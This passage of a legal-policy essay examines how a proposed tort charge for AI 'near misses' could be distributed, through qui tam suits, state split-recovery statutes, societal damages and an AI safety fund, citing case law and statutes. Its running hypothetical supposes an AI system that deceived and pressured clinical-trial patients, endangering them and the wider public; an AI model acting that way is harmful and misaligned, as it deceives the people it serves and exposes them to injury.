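Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had used false diagnosis codes to overcharge Medicare, the federal health insurance program. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed her case, ruling that relators are officers of the United States, whom the president must appoint. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) calls this the first ruling that the qui tam provisions are unconstitutional, and notes that it drew on concerns expressed by three Supreme Court justices.

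The Eleventh Circuit reversed the trial court's decision on September 1, 2026. It held that an officer must occupy a continuing position, whereas a relator's role lasts for one case and passes to nobody else. It also relied on the fact that relators receive a single payment if they win, rather than a salary. Four other federal appeals courts had upheld the provisions against the same objection. But the Eleventh Circuit sent two further arguments back to the trial court: that the president has too little control over relators, and that the Constitution gives the power they use to the president alone. Another firm's alert, Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, reported that other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. Relators can still sue, but whether the provisions are constitutional remains unsettled.

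The outcome would matter a good deal if Congress let patients sue developers in the name of the United States, but much less for a charge under state law, because these arguments concern the powers of the federal executive.

Officials can also keep control of a private suit after it begins. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Ventavia fired her the same day she reported concerns about the trials to the Food and Drug Administration. She then sued as a relator, alleging among other things that Pfizer had submitted fabricated or manipulated data. The government at first let her proceed alone, but later intervened to have the case dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with its public-health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal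 in November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026). Judge Willett wrote that the act "deputizes private citizens" but leaves the claims under the government's control.

This is a good answer to the complaint about accountability, but an official who can stop a foolish lawsuit can also stop a sound one that embarrasses the government. A government that depended on a developer's systems might be tempted to do so. *The New Qui Tam* still favors a similar arrangement for state labor and consumer laws, with private people bringing the cases and officials keeping broad authority to take them over. PAGA has a weaker check. Employees must first notify the labor agency, which can prevent their lawsuit by itself acting against the employer. The agency receives about 5,000 notices a year, so it probably cannot study many of them closely.

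A patient who sued for the near-miss charge under ordinary tort rules would face no such check. The lack of a check is easier to defend if the money belongs to the patient, as Encarnacion thinks retributive damages do. If the patient is instead being rewarded for a public service, the public has a reason to want some control over the lawsuit.

### Lawyers who choose cases for profit

Private enforcers choose the cases that pay best, which may not be the most important ones. If plaintiffs could collect the full risk component, lawyers would at least have a reason to pursue the most dangerous developers, because the award grows with the danger. A reward based only on costs would remove that reason and give lawyers little to gain from proving the full risk. This is the best argument for tying some of the reward to the size of the possible catastrophe. But a very small share could be enough,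 since 0.1 per cent of $80 billion is $80 million.

The profit motive also leads to lawsuits against employers who were trying to obey the law. Since 2024, PAGA has addressed this by generally capping what an employer pays at 15 per cent of the penalty if it took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving notice of a claim. Weil could not adopt this rule without giving up part of his scheme, because he wants even careful developers to pay for the risks they impose.

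John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, identified another problem with class actions. Most members of a class do not know that the case exists, so they cannot supervise their lawyer, who may accept poor terms for them in exchange for a high fee. Law & Liberty's *Can the Rule of Law Afford the Private Attorney General?* recounts that Coffee called such a lawyer an "independent entrepreneur" but wanted to rehabilitate the private attorney general, not abolish it. Paying the patients less could make this problem worse, because someone who stands to gain 500,000 dollars has less reason to watch the lawyer than someone who stands to gain 200 million, and may leave every decision to a lawyer who stands to gain 100 million.

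But a client with a great deal at stake may also settle for too little, because the claim also protects the other people the developer put at risk, and nobody represents them in the negotiation. Suppose the developer offers one patient 60 million dollars early in the case. The lawyer would take a third, or 20 million, and the patient would keep 40 million, two hundred times the original loss. If the patient refused, they would have a one-in-five chance of winning 800 million and would otherwise get nothing. That chance is worth 160 million dollars on average, but many people would prefer the certain 40 million, and a lawyer who had not yet spent much might prefer the certain 20 million. The developer would then pay 100 million dollars less than it would on average at trial, and it would also save on legal fees.

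Under PAGA, a judge must approve every settlement, and the parties must send the proposed terms to the labor agency and the court at the same time. The agency's involvement is important because both sides want approval and have no reason to point out that the settlement amount is too low. For a near miss, the judge would also need some estimate of the catastrophic risk, and the parties might have settled to avoid producing one. A court could withhold the lawyer's reward until that estimate was available, since the reward is meant to pay for producing it.

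## The view that the state should take most of the award

A patient who proves the risk of catastrophe may need a large reward, but on most assumptions that reward is a small part of the 80 billion dollars. The rest has to go somewhere, and Justice Rehnquist thought that a penalty imposed for the public should go to the state. Several American legislatures partly adopted this idea in the 1980s by passing split-recovery statutes, which send a fixed share of punitive damages to the state or a public fund. These statutes are a real example of decoupling, because the defendant pays the same total but the plaintiff receives less.

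*Split-Recovery* (Stevens, 1994) traces the proposal to at least 1983, when a writer on product liability suggested giving the state 90 per cent. Most legislatures worried more about the size of punitive awards than about who received them, and caps were the more common reform. *Assessing the Practicality and Constitutionality of Alaska’s Split-Recovery Punitive Damages Statute* (Dodson, 2000) counts at least 22 states with caps or fixed ratios. New Jersey, for example, limited punitive damages to $350,000 or five times the compensation, whichever was greater.

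A cap on the award reduces what the defendant pays and lets the plaintiff keep the rest. Under New Jersey's rule, each patient in the worked example could win at most $1 million, so the developer would pay $100 million for a risk valued at $80 billion. If the award is instead split between the plaintiff and the state, the developer still pays the full amount.

### From verdict to payment

Under Oregon's statute, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in 2023, the state's Department of Justice becomes a judgment creditor as soon as a jury returns a verdict that includes punitive damages, so the defendant owes the state its share directly. The plaintiff has five days to notify the department in writing. The plaintiff receives 30 per cent of the punitive award, 60 per cent goes to an account for victims of crime, and 10 per cent goes to an account for courthouse facilities and security. The defendant's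 payments go first towards compensatory damages and legal costs, so the state normally waits until the plaintiff has recovered the actual loss.

Under this rule, a patient awarded 800 million dollars would receive 240 million, crime victims would get 480 million, and the courthouses would get 80 million. The lawyer's fee comes out of the patient's share, but it may not exceed 20 per cent of the whole punitive award, which in this case is 160 million dollars.

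States differ on who pays the lawyer's fee, and this can matter as much as the percentage the state takes. Suppose a jury awards 900,000 dollars in punitive damages, the lawyer charges a third of the whole award, and the state takes half. If the fee comes off first, the state and the plaintiff receive 300,000 dollars each. If the state takes its half first, it receives 450,000 dollars and the plaintiff keeps 150,000 after paying the lawyer. If the state took 75 per cent first, the plaintiff would receive 225,000 dollars and owe the lawyer 300,000. Oregon prevents this by capping fees. Utah makes the state and the plaintiff share the fee in proportion to what each receives, and Iowa subtracts it before paying anyone.

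### The states that take a share

Thirteen states have passed split-recovery statutes. Sharkey counted eight in force in 2003, and *Split Recovery Statutes*, a 2011 survey by the legal research group The Sedona Conference, also listed eight. Iowa, Oregon and Utah have since changed their rules. The other rows in this table show the law as of the 2011 survey.

| State | Public share of punitive damages | Cases covered | Destination |
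|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 50% | All | General fund |
| Georgia | 75% | Product liability only | State treasury |
| Illinois | Whatever the judge decides | All | Department of Human Services |
| Indiana | 75% | All | Victims of violent crime |
| Iowa | At least 75% after fees | Conduct not directed at the plaintiff, with exceptions | Legal aid and insurance assistance |
| Missouri | 50% | All | Tort victims |
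| Oregon | 70% | All | Crime victims and courthouses |
| Utah | 50% above $50,000 | All | Victim services |

As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 154* (2025) would have ended Utah's split of punitive damages for judgments entered on or after May 11 of that year. The version that passed, *Punitive Damages Amendments* (2025), kept the split but moved the state's share from the general fund to services for victims.

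Another act, the Utah Legislature's *Punitive Damages Amendments* (2026), kept the split but barred insurers from considering a customer's exposure to punitive damages when setting premiums. Utah already prohibited them from insuring against punitive damages. Both rules would obstruct the near-miss charge, because Weil relies on insurance to make large awards collectible.

The five statutes no longer in force were those of California, Colorado, Florida, Kansas and New York. According to the Sedona Conference, four of them had expiry dates and were mainly attempts to raise revenue. New York took only 20 per cent. California's legislature wrote in its 2004 statute that "extraordinary and dire budgetary needs" had forced it to act. Temporary statutes also gave plaintiffs a reason to delay their cases until the state's claim expired. Colorado's supreme court struck down that state's statute in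 1991, the only one of the five to be overturned in court, and the legislature repealed it in 1995.

### Iowa's two questions

Iowa is unusual because the plaintiff's share depends on whether the defendant directed its conduct specifically at the plaintiff. Under the current text of the Iowa Legislature's *Punitive or Exemplary Damages*, the jury must decide that question and whether the defendant showed "willful and wanton disregard for the rights or safety of another". Without such disregard, there are no punitive damages. If there are punitive damages and the defendant targeted the plaintiff, the plaintiff receives the full punitive award. If the defendant did not target the plaintiff, the court first pays the costs and fees, then may give the plaintiff up to 25 per cent of the award and sends the remainder to a civil reparations trust fund.

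The rule resembles Colby's distinction between private and public wrongs. A hotel guest who humiliates an employee at gunpoint has directed his conduct at that employee, who would keep the whole award. A manufacturer that sells thousands of dangerous heaters has usually not singled out the buyer whose house burns down, so that buyer would keep at most a quarter of the award.

Juries can apply the test quite narrowly. In *Chadima v. National Fidelity Life Ins. Co.*, a 1995 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa, the plaintiffs sued their insurer for bad faith and won $34,029 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages. The jury found that the company had not directed its conduct at these plaintiffs, even though an insurer that handles a claim dishonestly knows whose claim it is, so they could keep no more than $25,000 of the punitive award.

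Deducting the lawyer's fees also causes disputes, since every dollar allowed to the lawyer leaves less for the fund. In an opinion on FindLaw, the Iowa Supreme Court reviewed a fee award in a case where the jury had found that the conduct was not aimed at the plaintiff.

In 2023 the legislature made exceptions for claims against medical providers over patient care and for claims involving commercial vehicles. In those cases the plaintiff now keeps the whole award, whatever the answer to the second question. A bill in the Iowa Legislature's 2025–26 session would restore the 25 per cent limit in medical cases. The exceptions have no obvious principle behind them. If a clinic in Iowa had carelessly endangered the patients in the clinical trial, the patients might keep all of any punitive damages against the clinic but only a quarter of those against the AI developer.

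The second question would be hard to answer in the patients' case against the developer. The system deceived particular people, but the developer released it to customers in general and may never have heard of the trial. A jury would probably answer no, and each patient could then keep $200 million of the $800 million award. If the jury answered yes, each patient would keep the full $800 million, including the part based on the danger to everyone else.

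Iowa's test therefore rests on a sensible question, but the jury should not have to apply one answer to the whole award. A deceived patient's award could include some money for the insult to that patient and far more for the risk to the world. Encarnacion proposes entering the two amounts on separate lines, which would let a court treat them differently.

### Whether the state takes the plaintiff's property

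The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Plaintiffs have argued that a split-recovery statute breaks this rule by taking money a jury awarded them.

The plaintiff won in *Kirk v. Denver Publishing* (1991), a challenge to a Colorado statute that took a third of any punitive award for the state's general fund and contributed nothing to the lawyer's fee. The court gave three reasons. The state acquired no interest in the judgment until the plaintiff had collected it, so the money was already the plaintiff's. Making the injured person contribute did nothing to deter the misconduct the award was meant to punish. And if the payment was a fee for using the courts, it was far too large, and people who used the courts without winning punitive damages did not pay it.

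Most other courts have disagreed. In *Gordon v. State* (1992), Florida's supreme court upheld a statute that took 60 per cent of the award, reasoning that nobody has a vested right to punitive damages before judgment. A legislature could abolish them altogether, so it could also let plaintiffs keep only part of them. The Sedona Conference lists similar rulings from Alaska, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Oregon.

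The Indiana case, *Cheatham v. Pohle* (2003), is the hardest test of this reasoning. After their divorce, Michael Pohle posted copies of nude photographs of Doris Cheatham, with her name and workplace, around the small community where they both lived. A jury awarded her 100,000 dollars in compensation and 100,000 in punitive damages. Indiana claimed 75,000 of the punitive damages for victims of violent crime. Cheatham argued that the state was taking her property and demanding her lawyer's services without pay, which Indiana's constitution forbids. The court rejected both arguments, holding that she had never owned more than the share the statute gave her and that nobody had forced her lawyer to take the case.

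This seems right as a matter of property law, but it does not rebut the moral claim that Colby and Encarnacion would make for Cheatham. Pohle set out to humiliate her, and victims of violent crime elsewhere in Indiana had no obvious connection with what he did. Iowa would have let her keep the full $100,000. Her case is a good reason for a state to distinguish between kinds of punitive damages before taking a share.

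Oregon's supreme court left less room for such a claim in *DeMendoza v. Huffman* (2002), brought when the statute still gave plaintiffs 40 per cent. According to Sharkey, the court held that punishment and deterrence serve only society's interests. Prison Legal News' *Oregon Seizure of Punitive Damages for Victim Fund Upheld* reports that the court also concluded that the plaintiffs never acquired a property interest in the state's portion, and that dividing the award did not interfere with the right to a jury trial because it did not reopen anything the jury had decided.

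The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also upheld Oregon's statute in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2007). Anup Engquist had won $250,000 in punitive damages from two coworkers at a state agency, so Oregon stood to collect most of a penalty for misconduct in its own department. The court held that her interest in the award was too speculative before judgment to count as property. Sanders, in *Uncle Sam and the Partitioning Punitive Problem*, treats the decision as the constitutional approval these statutes needed.

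Colorado's statute may also have failed because of how the legislature drafted it. The Sedona Conference notes that most other states acquire their interest at the verdict or judgment, so their share never becomes the plaintiff's property, and that most deduct the lawyer's fee before dividing the money. A legislature that wanted to take most of the near-miss charge could do the same.

### Whether the state's share is a fine

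Developers would have a different constitutional argument, based on the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), a jury awarded about 51,000 dollars in compensation and 6 million in punitive damages to a small waste company that a national competitor had tried to drive out of business. The Supreme Court held that the ban did not apply, because the government neither brought the case nor had any right to share in the award. It did not decide whether the ban would apply if the government had a right to a share.

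That question has mattered more since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), which applied the ban on excessive fines to the states. If Iowa took $60 billion of the $80 billion, the developer could argue that the payment was a fine and that it was excessive. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offense.

Weil's formula is a decent reply because it sets the total at the harm the developer should have expected. But the developer might have been careful, and a court could well find 80 billion dollars grossly disproportionate to an honest mistake. The state could also argue that the charge is a price for dangerous activity rather than a punishment, as Colby suggests. A court might not accept that description, because the Supreme Court has treated deterrence as one of the traditional purposes of punishment.

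Sending the money to the state would weaken the windfall objection, but it might give the developer a defense it would not have if the patients kept everything. The Constitution's separate limits on punitive damages would apply either way.

### What the states have collected

Iowa's trust fund is small. It held roughly 1.015 million dollars in September 2023, according to letters from the Executive Council of Iowa (2023), a body of five elected officials that controls the fund. The attorney general's office had no record of any grant from it since 2016. The council then awarded 989,424 dollars to Iowa Legal Aid, in three annual payments, to employ one lawyer for veterans and two for people in rural areas.

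By June 30, 2025 the fund held about 355,000 dollars, according to the Iowa Legislature. Two payments of 329,808 dollars account for almost all of the drop in its balance, which suggests that hardly any new money had arrived in nearly two years. The final payment followed in January (Iowa Legislature, *Executive Council Meeting*, 2026), leaving about 25,000 dollars unless other money had come in.

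*Fiscal Note H.B. 268* (2024), the Utah Legislature's cost estimate for a proposed change to the split, reported that the revenue at stake was unknown and that there was no basis for estimating it, even though Utah had been taking a share for 35 years. California's attorney general predicted that the state's statute would raise 450 million dollars but could not support the figure, and the legislature let the statute expire. No national total appears to exist.

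Punitive damages are rare, which must explain some of the shortfall. The parties to a lawsuit can also keep money from the state by settling.

### Settling to cut out the state

Suppose a jury awards 10 million dollars in punitive damages and the state is due 75 per cent. If the court enters judgment, the defendant pays 10 million and the plaintiff receives 2.5 million. They can instead settle for 6 million and call all of it compensation, which leaves the defendant 4 million better off, the plaintiff 3.5 million better off and the state with nothing. The Sedona Conference warns that split-recovery statutes encourage parties to do this between the verdict and the judgment. Sanders thinks such settlements are so easy to arrange that Congress should drop the idea of a federal split and increase the existing tax on punitive damages instead. But compensation for physical injuries is generally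 free of federal income tax, so injured plaintiffs would still have a reason to relabel the money.

Settlements are usually private, so it is unclear how often plaintiffs and defendants make these bargains. Giving the state an early claim, as Oregon does, makes it easier for officials to learn about the award, but the parties can always settle before the jury reaches a verdict.

The biggest Oregon case shows that a state may have to bargain even when it has a judgment. A jury ordered Philip Morris to pay 79.5 million dollars in punitive damages to the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker. After the litigation that produced *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the company paid her share but argued that Oregon had given up the state's share in a 1998 settlement between the states and the tobacco industry. Oregon's supreme court ruled for the state in 2011. The law firm Smith Freed reports that Philip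 Morris then paid the state more than 102 million dollars, including interest, and that the state gave 46 million of it, or 45 per cent, to the Williams estate under an earlier agreement.

The state was due 60 per cent of the award but gave up 45 per cent of its share, which left it with about a third of the award. The estate received the other two-thirds before paying its lawyers, who had helped the state in the second round of litigation. Even so, Oregon collected about 56 million dollars from one case, more than fifty times the 2023 balance of Iowa's fund.

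The estate and its lawyers then disputed the lawyers' share of the 46 million dollars. The lawyers wanted 18.4 million under their 40 per cent agreement, but the estate paid them 8.4 million, relying on Oregon's 20 per cent cap. The trial court ruled for the lawyers, and the estate appealed in *Williams v. Gaylord*. The split was intended to limit a windfall, but it had led to two more lawsuits, one between the company and the state and the other between the estate and its lawyers.

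In a near-miss case, the parties would have much more to gain from a settlement that cuts out the state, so the state would need the right to approve a settlement even before the verdict.

### Juries and lawyers who know about the split

Jurors who know that most of the money will go to crime victims or legal aid may feel freer to award a large sum, or they may award less if they mainly want to help the plaintiff. In the Oregon case *Honeywell v. Sterling Furniture*, a trial judge told the jury how the statute would divide any punitive damages. According to Public.Law's *Distribution of punitive damages*, the appeals court thought this introduced improper considerations into the jury's deliberations.

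California prohibited judges from telling jurors how awards would be split, but the state's Chamber of Commerce still feared that the statute would encourage larger awards and opposed extending it. The Sedona Conference lists the same concern but does not measure the effect. The simplest precaution for the near-miss charge would be to have jurors estimate the probability and cost of each catastrophe and let the judge divide the money.

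In June 2023 an Oregon jury found the electricity company PacifiCorp responsible for damage from wildfires in 2020. It awarded 17 plaintiffs 73 million dollars in compensation and another 18 million in punitive damages. OPB (2023) reported that the state would receive 70 per cent of the punitive damages. The plaintiffs would share the remaining 5.4 million, or about 318,000 dollars each, before paying their lawyers. KGW's *Plaintiffs in Pacific Power wildfire lawsuit may not receive much* gave the example of a survivor who owed half of that share to a lawyer and then paid income tax. A survivor who also had to pay tax on the lawyer's portion could be left with almost nothing.

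One experienced Portland lawyer told KGW that lawyers there often do not mention punitive damages in smaller cases because they do not want jurors to think that most of that money will go to the government. This is one lawyer's account, but it fits the incentives. Similarly, the patients in the clinical trial would have no reason to raise the danger of extinction if their share of the award were too small.

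### The state's interest in large awards

A government that receives most of an award has a reason to want it to be large. In 2011, Oregon's *House Bill 3525*, an act about improving courthouses, cut the plaintiff's share from 40 to 30 per cent. The money it took from plaintiffs went to the court system, whose judges preside over the trials and hear the appeals.

No judge's salary depends on the account, so this is much less troubling than *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), where the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case earned money only when he convicted. But the amounts can be large enough to raise suspicion. Stempel (2026), in *Berkshire-owned utility's wildfire lawsuits head to Oregon Supreme Court*, reported in November that the state's highest court was reviewing a decision that had thrown out $1.25 billion in awards against PacifiCorp because of an error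 in the jury instructions. The company's total exposure could reach tens of billions of dollars. The lower court's ruling is some evidence that Oregon judges will throw out awards that might benefit their own courthouses.

With an 80-billion-dollar charge, the state's interest would be hard to ignore. Under Iowa's rule, the trust fund could receive about 60 billion dollars, less fees, which by statute the state could spend only on legal help for poor people and insurance assistance. That could pay for about 60,000 grants the size of the last one. A legislature would surely change the fund's purpose before long, and it might come to depend on an award from the next near miss to balance its budget.

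The state also regulates the developer and may buy its products. Officials who expected a large payment might delay shutting down a dangerous program until after the verdict, while officials who relied on the developer's systems might prefer a small award and a quick settlement. Paying the money into a fund outside the state's ordinary budget would reduce the incentive to delay but not the incentive to settle for too little.

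### Fixed, capped and sliding shares

Taking a fixed percentage of the award would reduce the windfall but not remove it. Iowa's 75 per cent share would cut each patient's 800 million dollars to 200 million, still a thousand times the loss from the side effects. A patient who was the only person injured would keep 20 billion dollars. Both sums far exceed what most of the assumptions about legal costs would require and any plausible award for the insult to one patient.

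Raising the percentage would help in the near-miss case but hurt people like Cheatham, so no single percentage works well for both. The state would have to take 99.75 per cent to bring a patient's 800 million dollars down to 2 million, and that rate would leave Cheatham with 250 dollars.

A state could instead cap what the plaintiff keeps while still making the defendant pay everything. Or it could use a sliding share, which lets the plaintiff keep most of a small award but very little of each additional dollar in a large one. Utah's 50,000-dollar threshold is a mild version of a sliding share. The table compares Iowa's and Utah's rules with a cap of 2 million dollars and an illustrative sliding share that lets the plaintiff keep all of the first million dollars, 10 per cent of anything between 1 and 100 million, and 0.1 per cent of anything above that. The figures ignore legal fees and assume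 that, under Iowa's rule, the jury found the conduct was not directed at the plaintiff.

| Punitive award | Iowa's 25% | Utah's threshold and half | $2 million cap | Sliding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $2 million | $500,000 | $1.025 million | $2 million | $1.1 million |
| $800 million | $200 million | About $400 million | $2 million | $11.6 million |
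| $80 billion | $20 billion | About $40 billion | $2 million | $90.8 million |

The cap removes the windfall most completely. It would have to exclude the lawyer's fee, since nobody could pay for a 20-million-dollar case out of 2 million. But a plaintiff who has reached the cap gains nothing by proving a greater danger. Under the sliding share, proving another 10 billion dollars of expected harm would earn 10 million, which is enough to keep a legal team interested.

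A sliding share needs one adjustment for near misses. If the court applied the scale to each patient separately, a hundred patients would keep a total of 1.16 billion dollars, whereas a single patient would keep 90.8 million for revealing the same risk. The court should therefore apply the scale once to the whole 80 billion dollars and divide the patients' share equally among them, which would give each of the hundred 908,000 dollars. The scale should not apply to any sum awarded for the developer's contempt towards a particular patient, who could keep all of it.

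A cap or a steep scale would give the plaintiff a stronger reason to settle than Iowa's rule does, because the plaintiff would lose less by forgoing a judgment. A legislature that took nearly all of the award would have to let someone other than the plaintiff refuse a settlement.

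## The view that the money should go to those who were endangered

Oregon's split-recovery statute would send most of an 80-billion-dollar charge to crime victims and courthouses in Oregon, even though the court had calculated the charge from the danger to 8 billion people. The statute therefore would not resolve the complaint that everyone else in danger gets nothing. Sharkey proposed societal damages to address a similar complaint in ordinary injury cases.

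### Compensation for people outside the courtroom

Sharkey argues that when a jury hears that a company cheated thousands of customers and awards one of them millions, part of the award is really compensation for the others. She would have courts separate that part and use it to benefit them. The plaintiff would receive compensatory damages as usual, non-parties harmed by the same conduct would receive societal damages, and any purely punitive sum would be separate.

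One of Sharkey's examples is Debra Ciraolo, whom New York jail officers strip-searched after an arrest for a minor offense. The city had a clearly unconstitutional policy of searching everyone who arrived, with or without grounds for suspicion. A jury awarded Ciraolo $19,645 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court struck down the punitive damages in 2000 because cities are immune from them. City records showed that officers had searched about 65,000 people under the policy. If each of them had suffered as much as Ciraolo, the total harm would have been about $1.28 billion. Someone interested only in deterrence could let Ciraolo collect all of it, but Sharkey would divide it among the people searched.

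The case also shows how hard it is to measure harm to people who have not testified. The city later settled a class action for 50 million dollars, which covered 50,000 searches at an average of 1,000 dollars each. A settlement is a compromise, so the actual harm may have been greater. But a court that multiplied Ciraolo's loss by 65,000 could have charged the city many times the actual harm.

Sharkey calls injuries to identifiable people specific harms. She uses the term "absent plaintiffs" for those who could have sued but did not, like the others searched in New York. More controversially, she would include "quasi-plaintiffs", whose injuries are too slight to support a lawsuit. Mary Howard, an assistant manager at a Nebraska truck stop, won $1,000 in compensation and $2,000 in punitive damages over a coworker's sexual harassment. The coworker had treated four other women similarly, and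 Sharkey suggests that the jury could have assessed the harm to each of them too. She compares this to a court order desegregating a school, which helps every child there even if only one sued. The comparison is imperfect because such an order governs future conduct, while societal damages would make the defendant pay for past injuries that the law does not recognize as grounds for a lawsuit.

For specific harms, Sharkey proposes a class action that begins after the first plaintiff has won. The same jury would decide whether the defendant had been reckless, hear evidence about other victims and set a sum for each. Those victims could then collect from a fund or sue for themselves, and if they sued, the defendant would get credit for the money set aside for them. In *Wilson v. IBP*, a nurse at a meatpacking company had implied to a doctor that Wilson, an injured worker, was faking. Iowa's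 supreme court allowed 2 million dollars in punitive damages, partly because the company's policies affected other injured workers. Wilson received 500,000 dollars, and the rest, after legal fees, went to the state's general-purpose fund. Under Sharkey's proposal, the jury would have worked out what Wilson's coworkers had lost, and the money would have gone to them.

Defendants could object that the other victims can see whether the first plaintiff wins before committing themselves. Sharkey replies that defendants already face a similar risk, because later plaintiffs can sometimes rely on an issue that an earlier plaintiff won.

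For other harms, the victims cannot all be identified. Cigarettes damage public health in general, and customers may never learn which company defrauded them. For these harms, Sharkey would have the legislature set a multiple of compensatory damages, such as five times for insurers that refuse claims in bad faith. The extra money would go into a fund for that kind of harm, such as an insurance assistance program. A split-recovery statute could do much the same if it sent the money from each kind of wrong to a matching fund.

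### The Dardinger case

In *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court created a fund of this kind without waiting for the legislature. The case concerned Esther Dardinger, whose breast cancer had spread to her brain. In 1997 Herbert Newton, a specialist at Ohio State University's James Cancer Hospital, began delivering chemotherapy to the tumors through an artery. After two treatments, the largest of the three tumors had shrunk significantly and another had nearly disappeared.

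Esther Dardinger's insurer, Anthem, paid for the first three of twelve planned treatments but refused to pay for the fourth. The consultant who recommended refusing had reviewed the request for ten minutes. Anthem told Newton's office by telephone that the treatment was experimental, wrote the same day that she should not have it as an inpatient, and later gave other reasons. In July an Anthem employee told the family's insurance agent that the company had approved the treatment, but in August the employee said this had been a mistake. Dardinger died in November, aged 49, after spending her last days in great pain. Her husband Robert sued, claiming that Anthem had shortened her life and made her suffer needlessly.

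The jury awarded 2.5 million dollars in compensation and 49 million in punitive damages. The court thought the punitive award was excessive and offered Robert Dardinger 30 million instead, on condition that he keep only 10 million of it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ohio Supreme Court Grants $32.5 Million Punitive Damages*, the other 20 million would pay the litigation fees, and what remained would establish the Esther Dardinger Fund for cancer research at the James Cancer Hospital. If the lawyers took a third of the 30 million, the fund would have received 10 million.

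FindLaw's *Why the Future of Punitive Damages May Only Grow Brighter* quotes the court as saying there was a "philosophical void" between the reasons for awarding punitive damages and the way courts distributed them. The judges wanted to reward Robert Dardinger's effort, to avoid discouraging later plaintiffs, and to spend the rest on a public good that would offset the harm.

The dissenting judges objected that the court had acted without a statute, unlike every other American court that had divided punitive damages, and they feared that judges would send money to their favorite charities. Sharkey thinks this objection goes too far, because courts created the law of punitive damages and can adapt it. She would have let the court compensate other Anthem customers whose claims the company had refused in bad faith. But paying for cancer research did not repair those customers' losses, and choosing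 a public cause to support is closer to taxing and spending. She concludes that the court "may have exceeded its authority". That seems right, since a customer whose heart surgery Anthem had refused to cover would have gained nothing from the fund.

The worry about favorite charities was also reasonable. Justice Paul Pfeifer, who wrote the majority opinion, was an Ohio State graduate. The fund also benefited the hospital that employed Newton, who had testified in the case. Nothing suggests that this affected his testimony, but an expert in a later case could hope that a large award would bring money to his own employer.

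### Applying the theory to a near miss

The clinical trial has some victims who fit Sharkey's categories and many more people who do not.

| People | Effect on them | Closest category | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured patients who have not sued | Side effects | Absent plaintiffs | Full compensation |
| Deceived patients without side effects | Deception or pressure | Quasi-plaintiffs | A modest payment |
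| Everyone else alive | A one-in-a-million risk of death | Diffuse harm, if it is harm at all | Spending on prevention |

Compensating the patients would use very little of the money. Suppose the system deceived a thousand of them, including the hundred who had side effects. Paying the other 900 patients 10,000 dollars each would cost 9 million dollars, about a hundredth of one per cent of the 80 billion. It would also partly answer the complaint about luck, since deceived patients who stayed healthy would also be paid.

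Almost all the money therefore corresponds to people the developer endangered but did not injure. Sharkey's original theory does little to support paying them, because even the diffuse harms it covers, such as those from smoking, are losses people actually suffered.

Sharkey's later paper, *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (2021), fits a near miss better because it puts more weight on deterrence. She argues that courts often use the language of punishment when they are really trying to stop companies from harming the public, and that the sum needed to deter a company would equal the plaintiff's loss only by coincidence. A fund created by a legislature, a court or a settlement could receive the extra money. Damages set this way can reflect a danger even if nobody was hurt. But the fund's beneficiaries would then not have the claim to the money that injured people would have,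 and choosing them becomes a question of public policy.

In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argued that existing tort principles can resolve many AI cases and that different uses of AI need different liability rules. They address harm that AI systems cause, so applying Sharkey's theory of societal damages to a near miss would extend it to a new kind of case.

### Weil's AI safety fund

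Weil proposes putting a portion of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which could pay for prevention. The Harvard College (2026) notice of his February talk does not mention the fund, but the notice is too short to show that he has dropped the idea.

The fund's portion could be large. Suppose the lawyers need 2 billion dollars to bring the case, and a jury awards each of the hundred injured patients 20 million dollars for the developer's contempt, another 2 billion in total. Even these generous figures would leave 76 billion dollars, or 95 per cent of the charge, for the fund.

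How the fund spends this money can affect deterrence. If it pays for 5 billion dollars of research that the developer would otherwise have bought, the developer's net loss is 75 billion, not 80 billion. The fund should therefore support work that developers have little reason to pay for, such as independent testing or research that their competitors could use freely.

Justice Terry Butts of Alabama suggested another use for such money in a case about an insurer that had sold an elderly woman a worthless policy. He thought the public's share of the punitive damages should go to the department that regulated insurers, as an investment in deterrence, instead of to the state's general budget. By the same reasoning, the near-miss charge could pay for a public agency that tests AI systems. An agency funded only by the charge would run out of money if developers became safer, and it would have a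 financial reason to find near misses, so it would need other income too.

A court could also require the developer to reduce the danger. In *Miller v. Cudahy Co.* (1984), a federal judge in Kansas awarded landowners 10 million dollars in punitive damages for salt pollution but suspended the award to give the company a chance to clean up. Three years later the judge found that the company had no workable plan and had not made a good-faith effort, and refused to reduce the sum. An AI developer probably knows more about its own system than any outside researcher. But a court that waived 80 billion dollars in return for a 1-billion-dollar repair would destroy most of the deterrent, so the developer should get credit only for what it spends on work it would not have done anyway.

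### Whether prevention can repair a past risk

If exposing people to a risk that never materializes does not wrong them, there is no wrong for the fund to repair, and the case for it is that prevention is a good use of the money. But suppose the developer did wrong everyone by exposing them to a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If the fund reduces some other extinction risk by one in a million, everyone still alive gains as much chance of survival as the developer took from them. At $10 million per life, that gain is worth about $80 billion in total.

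This remedy resembles ordinary damages. Damages for a broken leg cannot undo the injury, but they give the injured person something of comparable value. Protection from a similar danger is arguably a closer substitute for lost safety than cash. If the fund could achieve the reduction for 8 billion dollars, a tenth of its money, that would repair the whole wrong, and corrective justice would give no reason to spend the other 72 billion in the same way.

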